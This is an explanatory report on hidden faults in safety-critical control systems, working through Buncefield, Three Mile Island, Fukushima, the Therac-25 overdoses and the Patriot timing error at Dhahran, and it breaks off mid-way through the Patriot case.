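# Hidden faults in safety-critical computer systems and the limits of automated decisions in nuclear and military settings

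## How computers come to control dangerous systems, and where faults hide

A safety-critical system is one whose failure can kill people or do other unacceptable harm. The traditional examples come from medicine, commercial aviation, nuclear power and weapons, and computers now handle much of the control in all four. Knight, in *Safety Critical Systems* (2002), points out that a heart pacemaker is largely a computer, and that electronic flight controls replaced much mechanical and hydraulic equipment in the Boeing 777. He expected computers to take on many more such jobs as hardware became cheaper and better. A computer that only passes on information can also be safety-critical. When London's ambulance service switched to computer-aided dispatch in October 1992, the new system all but stopped working as demand rose during the day, and Knight sees good reason to think that the delays killed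 or harmed people.

Computers have also taken over from older safety devices. An interlock is a mechanism, often in hardware, that blocks a dangerous action unless a stated condition holds. The door switch that stops a microwave oven is one example. In *The Therac-25*, a retrospective on a radiation machine that massively overdosed six people, Leveson finds that software now often replaces hardware interlocks and backups in medical devices, aircraft, nuclear plants and weapons. Software also often controls the hardware backups that remain. She connects this with a widespread belief that software, unlike hardware, does not fail.

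The replacements can be large. The protection system of the Sizewell B reactor in Britain shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. According to Knight, its completed design used more than 650 microprocessors and over 70,000 lines of code, any of which could contain a defect.

### One control loop, link by link

A tank of liquid under pressure has a relief valve on top that lets vapour out before the tank bursts. A sensor measures the pressure. A program, the logic, compares the reading with a limit and sends a command when the reading is too high. A small motor, the actuator, then moves the valve. A display shows the pressure and the valve's position to a person, who can also work the valve by hand. A reactor, an airliner and an air-defence battery have many more parts, but their control systems use the same five elements: sensor, logic, actuator, display and person.

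Each link can fail without anyone noticing, and one industrial accident provides examples of nearly all these failures. Early on 11 December 2005, petrol overflowed from Tank 912 at the Buncefield oil depot in Hertfordshire, England. The vapour exploded, injuring more than 40 people and starting a fire that lasted five days. *Buncefield*, by the British regulator, the COMAH Competent Authority, summarises what investigators found in over four years of work on the causes. The control loop was the same as the imaginary tank's, except that it controlled the level of petrol instead of pressure.

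A sensor that freezes at a believable value is much harder to spot than one that goes dead, because the systems that rely on it keep working correctly with a wrong number. At 3:05 in the morning, the gauge in Tank 912 stuck, and the control room screen showed a steady level while petrol kept flowing in.

The gauging system had three alarms, set at rising levels, but all three took their reading from the stuck gauge, so none of them could warn of an overfill. Later versions of the system could compare the tank level with the filling data and raise an alarm when the two disagreed, but the depot did not have that feature.

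A display shows whatever its designers connected to it, which may not be the state of the plant. An indicator for a relief valve can show that the program has sent the command to close while the valve is still open. The stuck valve at Three Mile Island in 1979 is the famous case. The Health and Safety Executive's *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* describes a similar mismatch at a Welsh refinery in 1994, where a control valve was shut while the control system indicated that it was open. The problem at Buncefield was simpler, because the screen could show the full status of only one tank at a time, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of four others.

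The person at the end of this chain can behave reasonably and still be wrong. Supervisors at Buncefield would let a tank fill until an alarm sounded, and that night none did. Too many alarms can be about as unhelpful as none to someone trying to work out what is happening. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre records that operators at Milford Haven did not know the outlet valve had stuck closed, and that the process upset set off more alarms than they could deal with.

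Faults can also hide in the actuator. A relief valve may seize after years without moving, and nobody finds out until it is commanded to open. The Buncefield screen had a red emergency stop button that should have closed all the tank valves, but nobody had ever connected it, and some of the supervisors did not know this.

Tank 912 had one more protection, a separate switch set above the three alarms. It should have sounded its own alarm and closed the valves on the incoming pipelines without waiting for a supervisor. Technicians tested it by raising a lever that imitated a high level of liquid. Afterwards they had to put the lever back and lock it in place with a special padlock. The installer's staff left the padlock off, apparently because they took it for an anti-tamper device. The Health and Safety Executive's *Safety alert to operators of COMAH oil/fuel storage sites* (2010), first issued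 in 2006, explains that without the lock, such a switch can be inoperative in normal service and still appear to work when tested. Petrol began to spill from the roof of Tank 912 at 5:37, two and a half hours after the gauge had stuck.

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers use three terms for the stages by which a system goes wrong. A fault is a defect in the system, an error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces, and a failure is wrong behaviour visible from outside the system. *Software Reliability and Safety in Nuclear Reactor Protection Systems* (Lawrence, 1993), written for the US nuclear regulator, gives an example in which a wire breaks (fault), one bit of memory stays at 1 whatever the program writes there (error), and a calculation comes out wrong (failure).

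The stages can be far apart in time. Lawrence says the delay between a fault and its error can range from nanoseconds to years, and is infinite if the faulty code never runs. In *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (2004), Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues call a fault dormant until some input or condition activates it, and an error latent until something detects it. Here, a hidden fault means a defect that gives operators no sign of its presence until particular conditions occur. For example, the switch on Tank 912 was installed without its padlock on 1 July 2004, but the missing padlock didn't matter until seventeen months later.

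The gauge, by contrast, had shown plenty of signs of trouble. It stuck 14 times between the end of August 2005 and the accident. Supervisors sometimes freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and sometimes they called in the contractor. Nobody established the cause, and the operations manager did not know how often it was happening. Lawrence calls faults of this kind, which disappear when the system restarts, transient faults. In some computer systems they make up 50 to 80 per cent of all faults. He adds that some of them are really permanent defects that nobody has diagnosed. Once a restart clears the symptom, staff lose their best reason to look for the cause.

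Avižienis and colleagues note that equipment that watches for failures can itself fail, either by giving a false alarm or by staying silent when something has gone wrong. On a petrol tank, a false alarm interrupts a delivery, while a missed alarm may lead to an explosion, so a sensible designer accepts many false alarms. A false missile warning can do far more harm than an interrupted delivery, so the designer of a missile warning system cannot solve the problem by making the alarm more sensitive.

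### Worn parts and wrong designs

When a valve spring weakens with age, a relay burns out or a wire corrodes, a repair fixes the problem because the design was sound. A design fault is a defect in what somebody specified or built. It is present from the first day in every copy, and repairing a unit to its original state restores the fault too. Lawrence classifies all software faults as design faults because code does not wear out. The belief that Leveson describes is correct on that point, but software can still fail because of faults in its design.

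Design faults in software can come from mistakes in the code or in the written requirements. Suppose the requirement for the tank is that the valve must open above 10 bar. If a programmer types the comparison the wrong way round, a colleague can find the error by checking the program against the requirement. But suppose engineers replace part of the tank with one that can withstand only 8 bar, and nobody updates the requirement. The program then keeps the valve closed at 9 bar, as required, and the tank bursts. Checking the program against the requirement will never reveal this fault, because the requirement itself is wrong.

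Lawrence says that a system which fails while meeting its specification had a wrong specification, and he counts that as a design fault. But he earlier defines a fault as a deviation from the specification, and by that definition the burst tank had no fault. Avižienis and colleagues handle the case better because they judge failure by what the system was meant to do, regardless of its specification. They accept that, as a result, people may recognise such a failure only from the damage, and may then disagree about whether it was one. Knight finds defective specifications implicated in many serious failures.

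A spare unit helps protect against wear, but not against a design fault that both units share. Suppose wear causes a tank's pressure sensor to fail on one in a thousand of the occasions when it is needed. If a second sensor can also open the valve, and the two fail independently, both will fail on only one occasion in a million. Now suppose the fault is a bug in the computer's program, triggered by a rare combination of readings on one occasion in a thousand. A second computer running the same program and receiving the same readings will fail at the same time, so the chance of failure is still one in a thousand.

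Real equipment falls between these cases, and a small shared part is enough to spoil the sum. Write *p* for the chance that one unit fails when needed, and *c* for the share of those failures that has a cause common to both units. The chance of losing both is then roughly

*cp* + ((1 − *c*)*p*)²

If *p* is one in a thousand and *c* is a tenth, the first term is one in ten thousand and the second is less than one in a million. The pair is about a hundred times more likely to fail than it would be if the units were independent, and nearly all of that risk comes from the tenth of failures that the units share.

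Common-cause failure is the failure of several supposedly independent parts for one shared reason. Lawrence, who calls it common-mode failure, lists several causes: heat, dirt, a shared power supply, careless maintenance and a manufacturing defect in a batch from one vendor. He is most concerned about identical software on several computers. The usual remedy is to make the copies differ. Knight describes the Boeing 777's primary flight controls as three channels of three lanes each. The lanes within a channel use different processors and different compilers (the programs that turn written code into machine instructions), so a flaw in one make of processor affects only one lane per channel. A mistake in the requirements shared by all the lanes would still affect all nine.

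### Fail-safe and fail-deadly

Since designers cannot prevent every failure, they also choose how a system fails. A fail-safe system goes to a harmless state when it breaks or loses contact. Avižienis and colleagues define it as a system whose failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. On the tank, an electric motor can hold the relief valve shut against a spring, so that the spring opens it when the power is cut. Such a valve may be quite unreliable, opening and venting vapour at every power cut, but the tank will not burst. Lawrence makes the same distinction when he measures reliability by the time without any failure and safety by the time without a catastrophic one.

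The method depends on the system having a harmless state it can enter. Operators can shut down a reactor, though it still needs cooling, but an airliner at cruising height cannot stop.

A fail-deadly system attacks when it loses contact with headquarters. It is meant to deter enemies who know about it, because they cannot escape retaliation by destroying the headquarters that would order it. But a broken transmitter causes the same radio silence as a destroyed headquarters. The kind of fault that makes a fail-safe valve vent needlessly could therefore make a fail-deadly weapon fire when there has been no attack, unless another part of the system can distinguish between the two causes.

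### In, on and out of the loop

Military writing sorts automated systems by how much control a person has over their actions. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person approves. *"Human in the Loop" and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (Arms Control Association, 2026) quotes the US Defense Department's 2012 wording, which requires "human operator selection and authorization to engage specific targets". With a human on the loop, the system acts unless a person stops it. With the human out of the loop, it acts and nobody can intervene. On the tank, these would be a valve that waits for the operator to press a button, a valve that opens by itself but has an override, and a valve with no override. The Arms Control Association says states have not agreed on what the terms require in nuclear operations.

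The labels describe who has the power to act, but not what that person can find out. Buncefield's gauge alarms relied on a human in the loop, because petrol kept flowing until a supervisor acted. The separate switch was meant to work without human action. Both protections failed on the same night, so the accident is no reason to prefer either people or machines. The case for an automatic cut-off on tanks is still strong, because supervisors are busy and sometimes tired, and if the switch closes a valve unnecessarily, someone can reopen it an hour later.

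Nobody can undo a warhead strike or bring back an airliner's passengers after a missile has hit their plane. The central question below is when people may let a computer's output cause an irreversible act if no person can check that output.

Being able to check a system takes more than having a person present. The supervisor on duty at four that morning could have stopped the delivery by telephoning another terminal. But he had no flow reading of his own for that pipeline, and shortly before the explosion the flow rose from 550 to 900 cubic metres an hour without the supervisors' knowledge. They could work out the rate from the control room only by watching how fast the tank was filling, and the gauge that showed this had stuck.

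## The Three Mile Island light that showed the command, not the valve

A relief valve much like the one on the imaginary tank was central to the accident at Three Mile Island, a nuclear power station on the Susquehanna River in Pennsylvania. On 28 March 1979, the valve on the station's second reactor, TMI-2, opened when it should have but then stuck open. A light on the control panel led the operators to believe that it had closed, and they ran the plant on that belief for more than two hours. President Carter appointed the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island to investigate. Usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College, it reported in October 1979. The lawyer Mitchell Rogovin led a second inquiry for the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which reported in January 1980.

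### How water cooled the reactor

TMI-2 was a pressurised water reactor with two separate loops of water. In the first loop, pumps pushed water through the core, where the fuel rods heated it. A pressure of about 150 bar kept this water liquid although it was far hotter than 100°C. The water then flowed through metal tubes in the steam generators, where it heated the water in the second loop, called feedwater, through the tube walls. The feedwater boiled and its steam drove the turbine. The steam generators therefore both made steam for electricity and carried heat away from the reactor.

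A tall tank called the pressurizer was connected to the first loop. It held water with a cushion of steam above it that kept the pressure of the whole loop steady. The relief valve sat on top of this tank. When it opened, steam escaped down a drain pipe to another tank on the floor of the containment building, the sealed structure around the reactor. A second valve, the block valve, sat between the pressurizer and the relief valve, and the operators could shut it if the relief valve leaked or stuck open.

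The control room had no gauge for the water level in the reactor, so operators used the level in the pressurizer to judge how much water the loop held. This works as long as the rest of the loop is full of liquid, because any surplus or shortage then appears in the pressurizer.

A reactor keeps producing heat after the chain reaction stops, because the radioactive material left by fission continues to decay. Just after a shutdown, this decay produces about 6 per cent of the heat of normal operation, enough to destroy the core if water stops covering it.

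### The first eight minutes

The trouble began in the second loop, where a maintenance crew was clearing clogged resin from a polisher, one of the machines that purify the feedwater. The polishers' valves closed, probably because water had leaked into the air lines that operate them, as it had at least twice before. The feedwater pumps began to stop at 36 seconds past four in the morning, with the plant at 97 per cent of full power.

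The turbine shut down automatically two seconds later. The water in the first loop now had little to carry its heat away, so it grew hotter and expanded. The pressure rose to about 155 bar, and the relief valve opened. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the chain reaction. All of this was the normal response to a loss of feedwater.

The pressure then fell, and at thirteen seconds it was low enough for the relief valve to close. The control system cut the electric power that had opened the valve, and the light on the panel went out, but the valve stayed open.

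Meanwhile, three emergency feedwater pumps had started automatically. An operator saw that they were running but did not notice that a closed valve on each of the two supply lines was keeping their water from the steam generators. Two lights on the panel showed that these valves were closed. A yellow maintenance tag covered one light, and nobody knows why he missed the other. Staff had closed the valves for a test two days earlier, and investigators could not establish whether anyone had reopened them. Eight minutes into the accident, Craig Faust, one of the two control room operators, found the valves shut and opened them.

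The tag over the light, often mentioned in retellings, did not matter much, because losing the emergency feedwater for eight minutes did not significantly affect the outcome. The loss did distract the operators while they were trying to understand their main problem.

About two minutes into the accident, low pressure in the first loop automatically started the high pressure injection system, two large emergency pumps that added about 1,000 gallons (3,800 litres) of water a minute. About two and a half minutes later, the other operator, Edward Frederick, shut one pump down and throttled the second, cutting the flow to below 100 gallons a minute. The Kemeny Commission found that if the operators had left the injection alone, the core would have escaped damage even with the relief valve stuck open.

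### Why a leaking reactor looked full

Frederick cut the flow because the water level in the pressurizer was climbing fast. He later testified that he thought "we were soon going to have a solid system", meaning a loop full of water, with no cushion of steam. Pressure in a solid system is hard to control, and the operators had learned in training to avoid one.

The level first rose because the pumps were adding water faster than the valve was losing it, and because the water in the loop heated up again and expanded once the steam generators had boiled dry. But the pressure kept falling, and five and a half minutes into the accident it was so low that the water in the loop began to boil. Steam takes up far more room than the water it comes from, so the bubbles pushed water out of the reactor and into the pressurizer. The level there kept rising while the loop as a whole was losing water. The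 operators even began to drain more water through another pipe.

The pressurizer gauge correctly showed the water level in the pressurizer. The mistake was using that level to judge how much water was in the whole loop, which works only while nothing in the loop is boiling. The reading was therefore misleading in the kind of accident where the operators most needed to know how much water they had.

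The operators could have worked out from two other readings on the panel, temperature and pressure, that the water was boiling. Water at 300°C stays liquid at 150 bar, but it boils once the pressure drops to about 86 bar. As the Kemeny Commission pointed out, the panel had no direct indication that this combination meant steam. The operators also had no specific training in the dangers of boiling in the core, although Metropolitan Edison, which ran the plant, believed that the water had boiled in an incident a year earlier.

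George Kunder, the plant's superintendent of technical support, reached the control room at about 4:45. He had never seen the pressurizer level so high with the pressure so low. The operators said they had never seen it either, at the plant or in simulator training.

### Two hours of other clues

Checking the temperature of the drain pipe below the relief valve offered the best chance of finding the leak, because steam escaping through the valve heats the pipe. One emergency procedure gave 200°F (93°C) as the sign of an open valve, and another told operators to close the block valve at 130°F (54°C). Recorded temperatures that morning reached 285°F (141°C). But the pipe had been well above 130°F for weeks because one of the valves leading to it leaked slightly, and nobody had closed the block valve as the procedure required. William Zewe, the shift supervisor, remembered readings of around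 200°F from before the accident. He also knew that the relief valve had just opened, so he expected the pipe to take some time to cool. The earlier leak and the recent opening were each reasonable explanations for a hot pipe, and together they made a clear symptom of an open valve look normal.

At 4:11 an alarm signalled high water in the sump at the bottom of the containment building, a clear sign of a leak. The water had come through the relief valve and overflowed the drain tank. Someone in a neighbouring building telephoned Frederick to say the sump held more than six feet of water. He checked the plant's computer, which showed the same level, but he did not know where the water was coming from. At 4:20 the instruments that count neutrons in the core read higher than normal because steam was displacing water there. Soon after five o'clock the four main coolant pumps began to shake violently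 because they were now pumping steam as well as water. The operators feared damage to the pumps and piping, and by 5:41 they had shut down all four pumps, which ended the forced flow through the core.

The alarm system made it harder to pick out the signals that mattered. More than 100 alarms went off in the first minutes, and the operators could not suppress the trivial ones. One shift supervisor said that at least 52 alarms were lit even on an ordinary day. Faust later testified, "I would have liked to have thrown away the alarm panel." The Kemeny Commission found that Burns and Roe, the firm that designed the plant, had recognised during the design stage that too many alarms would be dangerous, but never resolved the problem.

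A computer printed a log of the alarms, which should have let the operators reconstruct the order of events, but the printer fell well over an hour behind and at one point jammed and lost information. Several instruments went off scale because their designers had not meant them to follow an accident, and some important indicators were on the back of the control panel.

At 6:22 the operators shut the block valve, two hours and 22 minutes after the relief valve had opened. It is not clear who thought of it. Leland Rogers, the site representative of the reactor's supplier, Babcock & Wilcox, recalled asking about the block valve in a conference call shortly after six. Frederick testified that a supervisor coming in for the next shift suggested closing it, and that the crew did so because they could think of nothing else to do.

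By then the top of the core was above the water. Some 32,000 gallons, over a third of the loop's capacity, had escaped in the first 100 minutes. The lost water still had to be replaced after the leak was stopped, but nobody turned the emergency injection up again for almost another hour. By 6:48 as much as two-thirds of the core may have been uncovered. The operators did not restore a strong, lasting flow until 8:26, and the water probably did not cover the core again until about 10:30.

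The Kemeny Commission estimated that the metal cladding had failed on about 90 per cent of the fuel rods, and that temperatures in the upper third or so of the core may have exceeded 4,000°F (2,200°C). It thought at most a few tons of fuel had become liquid, but warned that nobody could be certain until the core was examined. When engineers examined it in the 1980s, they found that about half of it had melted. Rogovin's inquiry calculated that if the block valve had stayed open, a large part of the fuel would have begun to melt within another 30 to 60 minutes. Only 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine reached the outside, while 7.5 million stayed in the reactor's cooling loop.

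The operators, who had earlier trusted a misleading light, doubted an accurate pressure reading that afternoon. Hot fuel cladding had reacted with steam to produce hydrogen, which exploded in the containment building at 1:50 p.m. People in the control room heard a thud, and a chart recorded a pressure jump of 28 pounds per square inch. The supervisor of operations looked at the chart within a minute or two, but he and his colleagues thought the instrument might have malfunctioned. They did not recognise that there had been an explosion until late the next day.

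### A light that came from an earlier failure

The light was added as a safety improvement after the relief valve at TMI-2 stuck open about a year before the accident. It was meant to help operators follow what the valve was doing, but its designers connected it to the valve's electrical command instead of the valve itself. The light could therefore show only whether the control system had sent the command to close. If the valve received that command but stuck open, which was the failure that had prompted the change, the light would look the same as if the valve had closed.

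The stuck valve was a fault in one piece of equipment, but the light had a design fault. Checking the light in normal service would not have revealed this fault, because the light was correct whenever the valve moved as commanded. Each uneventful operation therefore gave the operators another reason to trust the light.

The fault lay in instrumentation and control room design, not in software. The plant computer's alarm printer was far too slow for an accident, but nothing in the Kemeny Commission's findings suggests that a program calculated something wrongly. But wherever software issues commands, a programmer can easily make the same mistake of displaying the command instead of the equipment's actual state.

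The relief valve's official classification may explain why nobody caught the problem. The NRC required formal quality assurance only for equipment it classed as "safety-related", which the valve was not. Metropolitan Edison did not go beyond the requirement, so its quality assurance programme did not cover the valve.

### The warning from Davis-Besse

Eighteen months earlier, in September 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had faced almost the same situation with a reactor also supplied by Babcock & Wilcox. Its relief valve stuck open, the pressurizer level rose while the pressure fell, and the operators interfered with the emergency injection, apparently because they too relied on the level. They closed the block valve after about 20 minutes. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent power, so there was much less heat to remove, and the incident did no serious harm.

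Both Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC investigated, and people in both organisations understood what had happened. Thirteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a senior Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote in an internal memorandum that if the reactor had been at full power, it was "quite possible, perhaps probable" that the core would have lost its cover of water. He strongly urged the company to send operators clear instructions. In January 1978, an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make the same mistake again. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, independently analysed the combination of rising level and falling pressure. He sent his report in April 1978 to Babcock & Wilcox, which took nine months to answer.

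None of this reached the operators. Relief valves had stuck open nine times at Babcock & Wilcox plants before the accident, but the company did not tell its customers or highlight the failures in its training. The Kemeny Commission called the general problem a lack of "closure". People raised safety issues and studied them in some depth, but nobody had to reach a decision and pass the result on to those who needed it.

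A letter from the manufacturer might still have failed to reach the operators at Three Mile Island. Analysts without a nuclear background screened the reports from other plants and sometimes took months to pass them on. The man in the training department who reviewed the summaries often took several more months to get to them. Operators had one two-hour class a year on what had happened at other plants.

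The NRC made the gap worse by concentrating its licensing reviews on the sudden break of a large pipe, in which automatic systems have to do nearly everything because people have no time to act. A stuck relief valve causes a small leak that develops over hours, and the outcome depends on what the operators do. A major government study of reactor risks had shown in 1974 that such small leaks were much more likely than large ones and could have the same consequences. The Kemeny Commission concluded from that study's probabilities, and from American reactors' combined total of more than 400 years of operation, that the industry should have expected such an accident by then.

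### Operator error, or a control room that misinformed

Several investigations blamed the accident on operator error. They correctly noted that the emergency pumps came on automatically, and that if the crew had not throttled them, few people outside the industry would have heard of Three Mile Island. The Kemeny Commission agreed that inappropriate operator action was the major factor that turned an incident into a serious accident, but did not consider it the fundamental cause. It pointed to poor training, procedures that could be read as calling for the actions the operators took, failure to apply the lessons of earlier incidents, and the design of the control room.

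Davis-Besse is the best evidence for the commission's view. The crews there and at Three Mile Island both saw the level rise and the pressure fall, and both cut back the emergency water. This suggests that the mistake came from what they had in common, a reactor from the same supplier and no instructions for this kind of leak, rather than from unusual carelessness at Three Mile Island. All four men on duty at Three Mile Island held NRC licences and had learned the rule about never letting the system go solid.

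The crew was partly to blame, even though the light was wrong about the valve. The pressure, the drain pipe temperature and the water in the sump all pointed to a leak, and all were available within about twenty minutes. The staff had also ignored their own procedure on the hot drain pipe for weeks. If either Rogers or the incoming supervisor did prompt the closing of the block valve, then someone who had not spent two hours relying on the crew's explanation could see the right question quite quickly. The operators had evidence of a leak but lacked a reason to give it more weight than the light and the pressurizer level, which agreed with each other.

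"Operator error" accurately describes the last step in the accident but does little to help prevent the next one. Rogovin's inquiry similarly found that the main weaknesses in reactor safety lay more in management than in hardware. The Kemeny Commission concluded that, given all the deficiencies it had identified, an accident like this one was "eventually inevitable". This is a narrower claim than the sociologist Charles Perrow's later theory that some technologies make such accidents inevitable however well people run them. The commission's members disagreed about whether to modernise control rooms completely, but all believed that a few fairly cheap improvements would have made the accident much easier to manage.

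### New panels and new training

The Kemeny Commission recommended instruments that show the actual position of valves, an early statement of what is now a general design rule. It also recommended grouping the key measurements for an accident on a single panel, with a duplicate in the shift supervisor's office, and using computers to display them clearly along with diagnostic warnings.

The NRC turned much of this into requirements. Under *Task I.D*, part of its programme of changes after the accident, plant owners had to review the design of their control rooms and install a safety parameter display, a console that brings together the few readings that show whether the reactor is safe. The same programme required a meter showing how close the cooling water was to boiling, and an indication of relief valve position that came from the valve itself or from the flow in its discharge pipe. These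 two instruments provided the information that the crew of TMI-2 had lacked.

Training and procedures changed as well. The NRC required each shift to have a technical adviser with an engineering education who could think about the plant as a whole while others worked the controls. Plants rewrote their emergency procedures around symptoms such as falling pressure, so that operators could respond correctly before they knew the cause. The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in late 1979, partly to make sure that every plant learned of incidents like the one at Davis-Besse.

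Alarm overload proved harder to fix than the misleading light. Designers can correct an indicator by rewiring it, but to decide which of several hundred alarms to silence, they must predict which ones will matter in an accident nobody has yet seen. Operators at the Milford Haven refinery faced a similar overload fifteen years later.

### The water gauge at Fukushima

Measuring the real state of the plant does not help if the accident disables the instruments. On 11 March 2011 a tsunami cut off nearly all electric power at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan, and the control room of unit 1 lost its instruments. That evening workers used temporary power to restore the reactor's water-level gauge. At about 9:20 p.m. it showed the water some 20 centimetres above the top of the fuel, and later readings were higher still. But the water had probably fallen below the fuel hours earlier, and the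 core was already melting.

Unlike any instrument at Three Mile Island, this gauge measured the water level in the reactor vessel. It compared the pressure of that water with that of a reference column, a pipe beside the vessel that should always be full. The heat of the accident evaporated water from the column, which reduced the difference between the two pressures, and the gauge showed this as a high water level in the reactor. The reading was believable and wrong in the reassuring direction, so it helped persuade the emergency staff that they had more time than they did. Workers recalibrated the gauge in May, two months after the accident, and found the water more than five metres below where the top of the fuel should have been.

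## Software faults that wait for a rare moment or input

Some software faults produce an error only for an instant, or only after days of continuous running. The failure does not change the program, so engineers who examine the machine the next day often find nothing wrong. The four cases below come from a hospital radiation machine, an air-defence battery and two types of airliner. Engineers have explained the first three, but investigators are still working on the fourth, the Airbus recall of November 2025.

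### A radiation machine and a fast typist

Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) built the Therac-25 to treat cancer, and eleven were in use in the United States and Canada. Between June 1985 and January 1987, the machines gave six patients massive radiation overdoses, killing at least three. The fullest account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993). Leveson points out in *Medical Devices* that no official body investigated the accidents, so how AECL wrote and tested the software is only partly known.

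The Therac-25 gave two kinds of treatment. For electron treatment, it sent a weak beam of electrons into the patient, and magnets spread the beam over the treatment area. For X-ray treatment, it fired a beam about 100 times as strong at a metal target, which produced the X-rays. A turntable moved either the magnets or the target into the beam's path. The machine had to avoid firing the strong beam without the target in place. Hardware interlocks prevented this in an earlier model, the Therac-20, but AECL left most of that job to the software in the Therac-25.

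On 21 March 1986, an operator at the East Texas Cancer Center in Tyler was setting up an electron treatment. Most of her patients received X-ray treatment, and from habit she typed "x" instead of "e". She moved the cursor up, corrected the letter and pressed return to move past the other entries, which were correct. The screen showed the correct treatment, and she started the beam. The machine stopped and displayed "Malfunction 54", with a reading of 6 units delivered out of the 202 she had requested. She was used to minor stoppages, so she pressed the key to proceed.

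The patient had felt something like an electric shock and was trying to get off the table when the second burst hit him. The operator could neither see nor hear him, because the video monitor was unplugged and the intercom was broken. His prescribed dose was 180 rads. Later tests suggested that he had received between 16,500 and 25,000 rads over about a square centimetre, and he died five months later. A dose of 500 rads to the whole body kills about half the people who receive it.

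Leveson and Turner traced the overdose to two parts of the program that ran at the same time and shared variables. One part handled the keyboard, and the other read the entries and set up the beam, which included about eight seconds of setting several bending magnets. The program should have checked for corrections throughout that time and restarted the setup if it found one. But it checked only while a flag was on, and it switched the flag off after the first magnet. If the operator changed "x" to "e" after that and returned the cursor to the bottom of the screen before the eight seconds were up, the program went ahead with the strong beam meant for X-rays, while a separate routine, which read the corrected entry, turned the turntable to the position for electrons. Programmers call this a race condition, because the result depends on which of two activities finishes first.

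AECL's engineers spent a day testing the machine at Tyler and could not reproduce Malfunction 54. An outside firm looked for an electrical fault that might have shocked the patient and found none. The centre began using the machine again on 7 April. Four days later the same operator made the same correction for another patient, who died within three weeks.

This time the hospital's physicist, Fritz Hager, worked at the console with the operator until they could produce the message at will by making the correction quickly. When AECL tried the same steps, its engineer got no error until Hager explained how fast to type. An operator who had filled in the same screen for hundreds of patients was fast enough to set off a fault that an engineer testing the machine carefully would probably never have seen.

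### Every 256th pass

AECL corrected the editing fault, but the machine had another. On 17 January 1987, at a hospital in Yakima, Washington, an operator was using the turntable's third position, where a mirror reflects light onto the patient's skin to show where the beam will go. The beam should never fire with the turntable in this position.

While the operator prepared a treatment, the program ran the same set-up routine several hundred times. Each pass added 1 to a variable, and the program checked the turntable's position only when the variable was not zero. The variable occupied one byte, which can hold only 0 to 255, so adding 1 to 255 gave 0 and the program skipped the check on every 256th pass. The operator at Yakima happened to press the "set" button during one of those passes. The console showed a dose of 7 rads, but AECL later estimated that the patient, who died in April, had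 received 8,000 to 10,000.

An operator who leaves the turntable in the wrong place and presses the button at a random moment has one chance in 256 of triggering the fault. Someone who made that mistake a hundred times would still have about two chances in three of never seeing it. AECL fixed the fault with a small code change that set the variable to a fixed nonzero number on each pass instead of adding 1.

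### What the older machine had been hiding

The Therac-20's software contained the same editing fault. After the accidents at Tyler, a physicist at the University of Chicago found it on the machine his students used. Fuses had been blowing whenever a new class started, apparently because beginners entered and changed the settings in unusual ways. Independent protective circuits stopped the beam each time, so nobody was harmed.

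AECL therefore had a misleading record to work from when it designed the Therac-25. It reused routines from its earlier machines, which had run safely for years partly because they had interlocks that the new machine lacked. In its 1983 safety analysis, AECL excluded programming errors on the grounds that extensive testing had reduced them. It still estimated the chance that the computer would select the wrong mode at four in a billion, a figure for which Leveson and Turner found no justification.

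The company also assumed too quickly that it had found the cause of an accident. After an overdose in Hamilton, Ontario, in July 1985, its engineers could not reproduce the failure but suspected a switch that indicated the turntable's position. They modified the design and claimed that the machine was now at least 100,000 times safer, but four more overdoses followed.

Operators had little chance of noticing that something was seriously wrong. The screen reported most problems as "Malfunction" and a number from 1 to 64, which the operator's manual did not explain. A sheet attached to the machine at Tyler listed number 54 as "dose input 2". AECL later explained that this meant a dose either too high or too low, which call for opposite responses. After many malfunctions the operator could resume treatment with a single key, up to five times in a row. Staff had grown used to the messages, as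 operators at Three Mile Island had grown used to a hot drain pipe. A therapist at another clinic reported that on some days she saw 40 dose-rate malfunctions, all of which staff attributed to doses that were too low.

AECL's final corrections restored hardware safeguards, including a circuit that could cut off the beam after a single excessive pulse and an independent measurement of the turntable's position. These would protect patients from undiscovered programming errors as well as the two already found. The Therac-25 was unusual because its accidents involved coding errors. Leveson and Turner observe that most accidents involving computers come from mistakes in the software's requirements, such as conditions that nobody planned for.

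### A third of a second at Dhahran

The Patriot's fault at Dhahran came from such a condition. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an American barracks near Dhahran, Saudi Arabia. It killed 28 people and wounded 97, and the Patriot battery defending the area did not fire, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Computer Blamed for Patriot Failure*. The General Accounting Office, which investigates for the US Congress, explained the failure in *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992).

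When a Patriot's radar detects an object, the computer uses the object's speed and the time to predict where a missile of the expected kind will be when the radar next looks. The system then searches only a limited window around that point, called the range gate, and keeps tracking the object if it appears there. If the window is in the wrong place, the radar finds nothing and the system does not treat the object as a target.

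The computer kept time by counting tenths of a second since it was last started. To turn the count into seconds, it multiplied by 0.1. That number has no exact form in binary, just as a third has none in decimals:

0.1 = 0.000110011001100110011001100… in binary

The computer's registers, the small stores it used for arithmetic, held 24 bits, and it cut off whatever did not fit. GAO's figures match a number with 23 binary places, with the remaining bit presumably used for the sign. Multiplying 0.1 by 2²³, or 8,388,608, gives 838,860.8. The computer kept the 838,860 and dropped the 0.8, so the error in each tenth of a second was

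0.8 ÷ 8,388,608 ≈ 0.000000095 seconds

The battery had been running for more than 100 hours. In 100 hours there are 100 × 3,600 × 10 = 3,600,000 tenths of a second, and the total error was

3,600,000 × 0.000000095 ≈ 0.34 seconds

GAO calculated that this moved the window by 687 metres, which implies a missile speed of about 2,000 metres a second. The same error would have mattered far less for a slow aircraft.

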